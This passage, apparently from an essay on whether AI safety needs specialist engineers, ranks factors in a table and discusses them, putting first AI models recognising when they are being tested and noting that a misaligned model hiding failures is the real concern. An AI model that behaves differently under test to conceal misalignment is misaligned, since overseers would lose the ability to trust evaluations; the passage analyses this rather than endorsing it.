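| 2 | Some failures may be beyond repair | Strongly against, if such failures are possible |
| 3 | AI may speed up its own development | Against, by an uncertain amount |
| 4 | A few companies own frontier models | In favour, but only inside those companies |
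| 5 | Deployers can't inspect the model | Slightly against |
| 6 | The threat can come from the model itself | Little on its own |

Test recognition ranks first among these differences because it is already happening and because engineers can't take over a method without a reliable way to tell whether it has worked. Irreversible failure would matter more if Yampolskiy is right, but his argument concerns systems that do not exist yet. The effect of speed is also uncertain, because even people with access to a laboratory's private data are unsure how much AI is speeding up its research.

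Ownership affects who does the work more than whether anyone has to specialise in it. The limits on deployers reinforce this because they leave developers to correct the models, although a hospital can still do a good deal with ordinary access controls. The source of the threat matters least, although people mention it most often. A misaligned model that failed its tests openly would be a faulty product, which engineers have long experience in handling.
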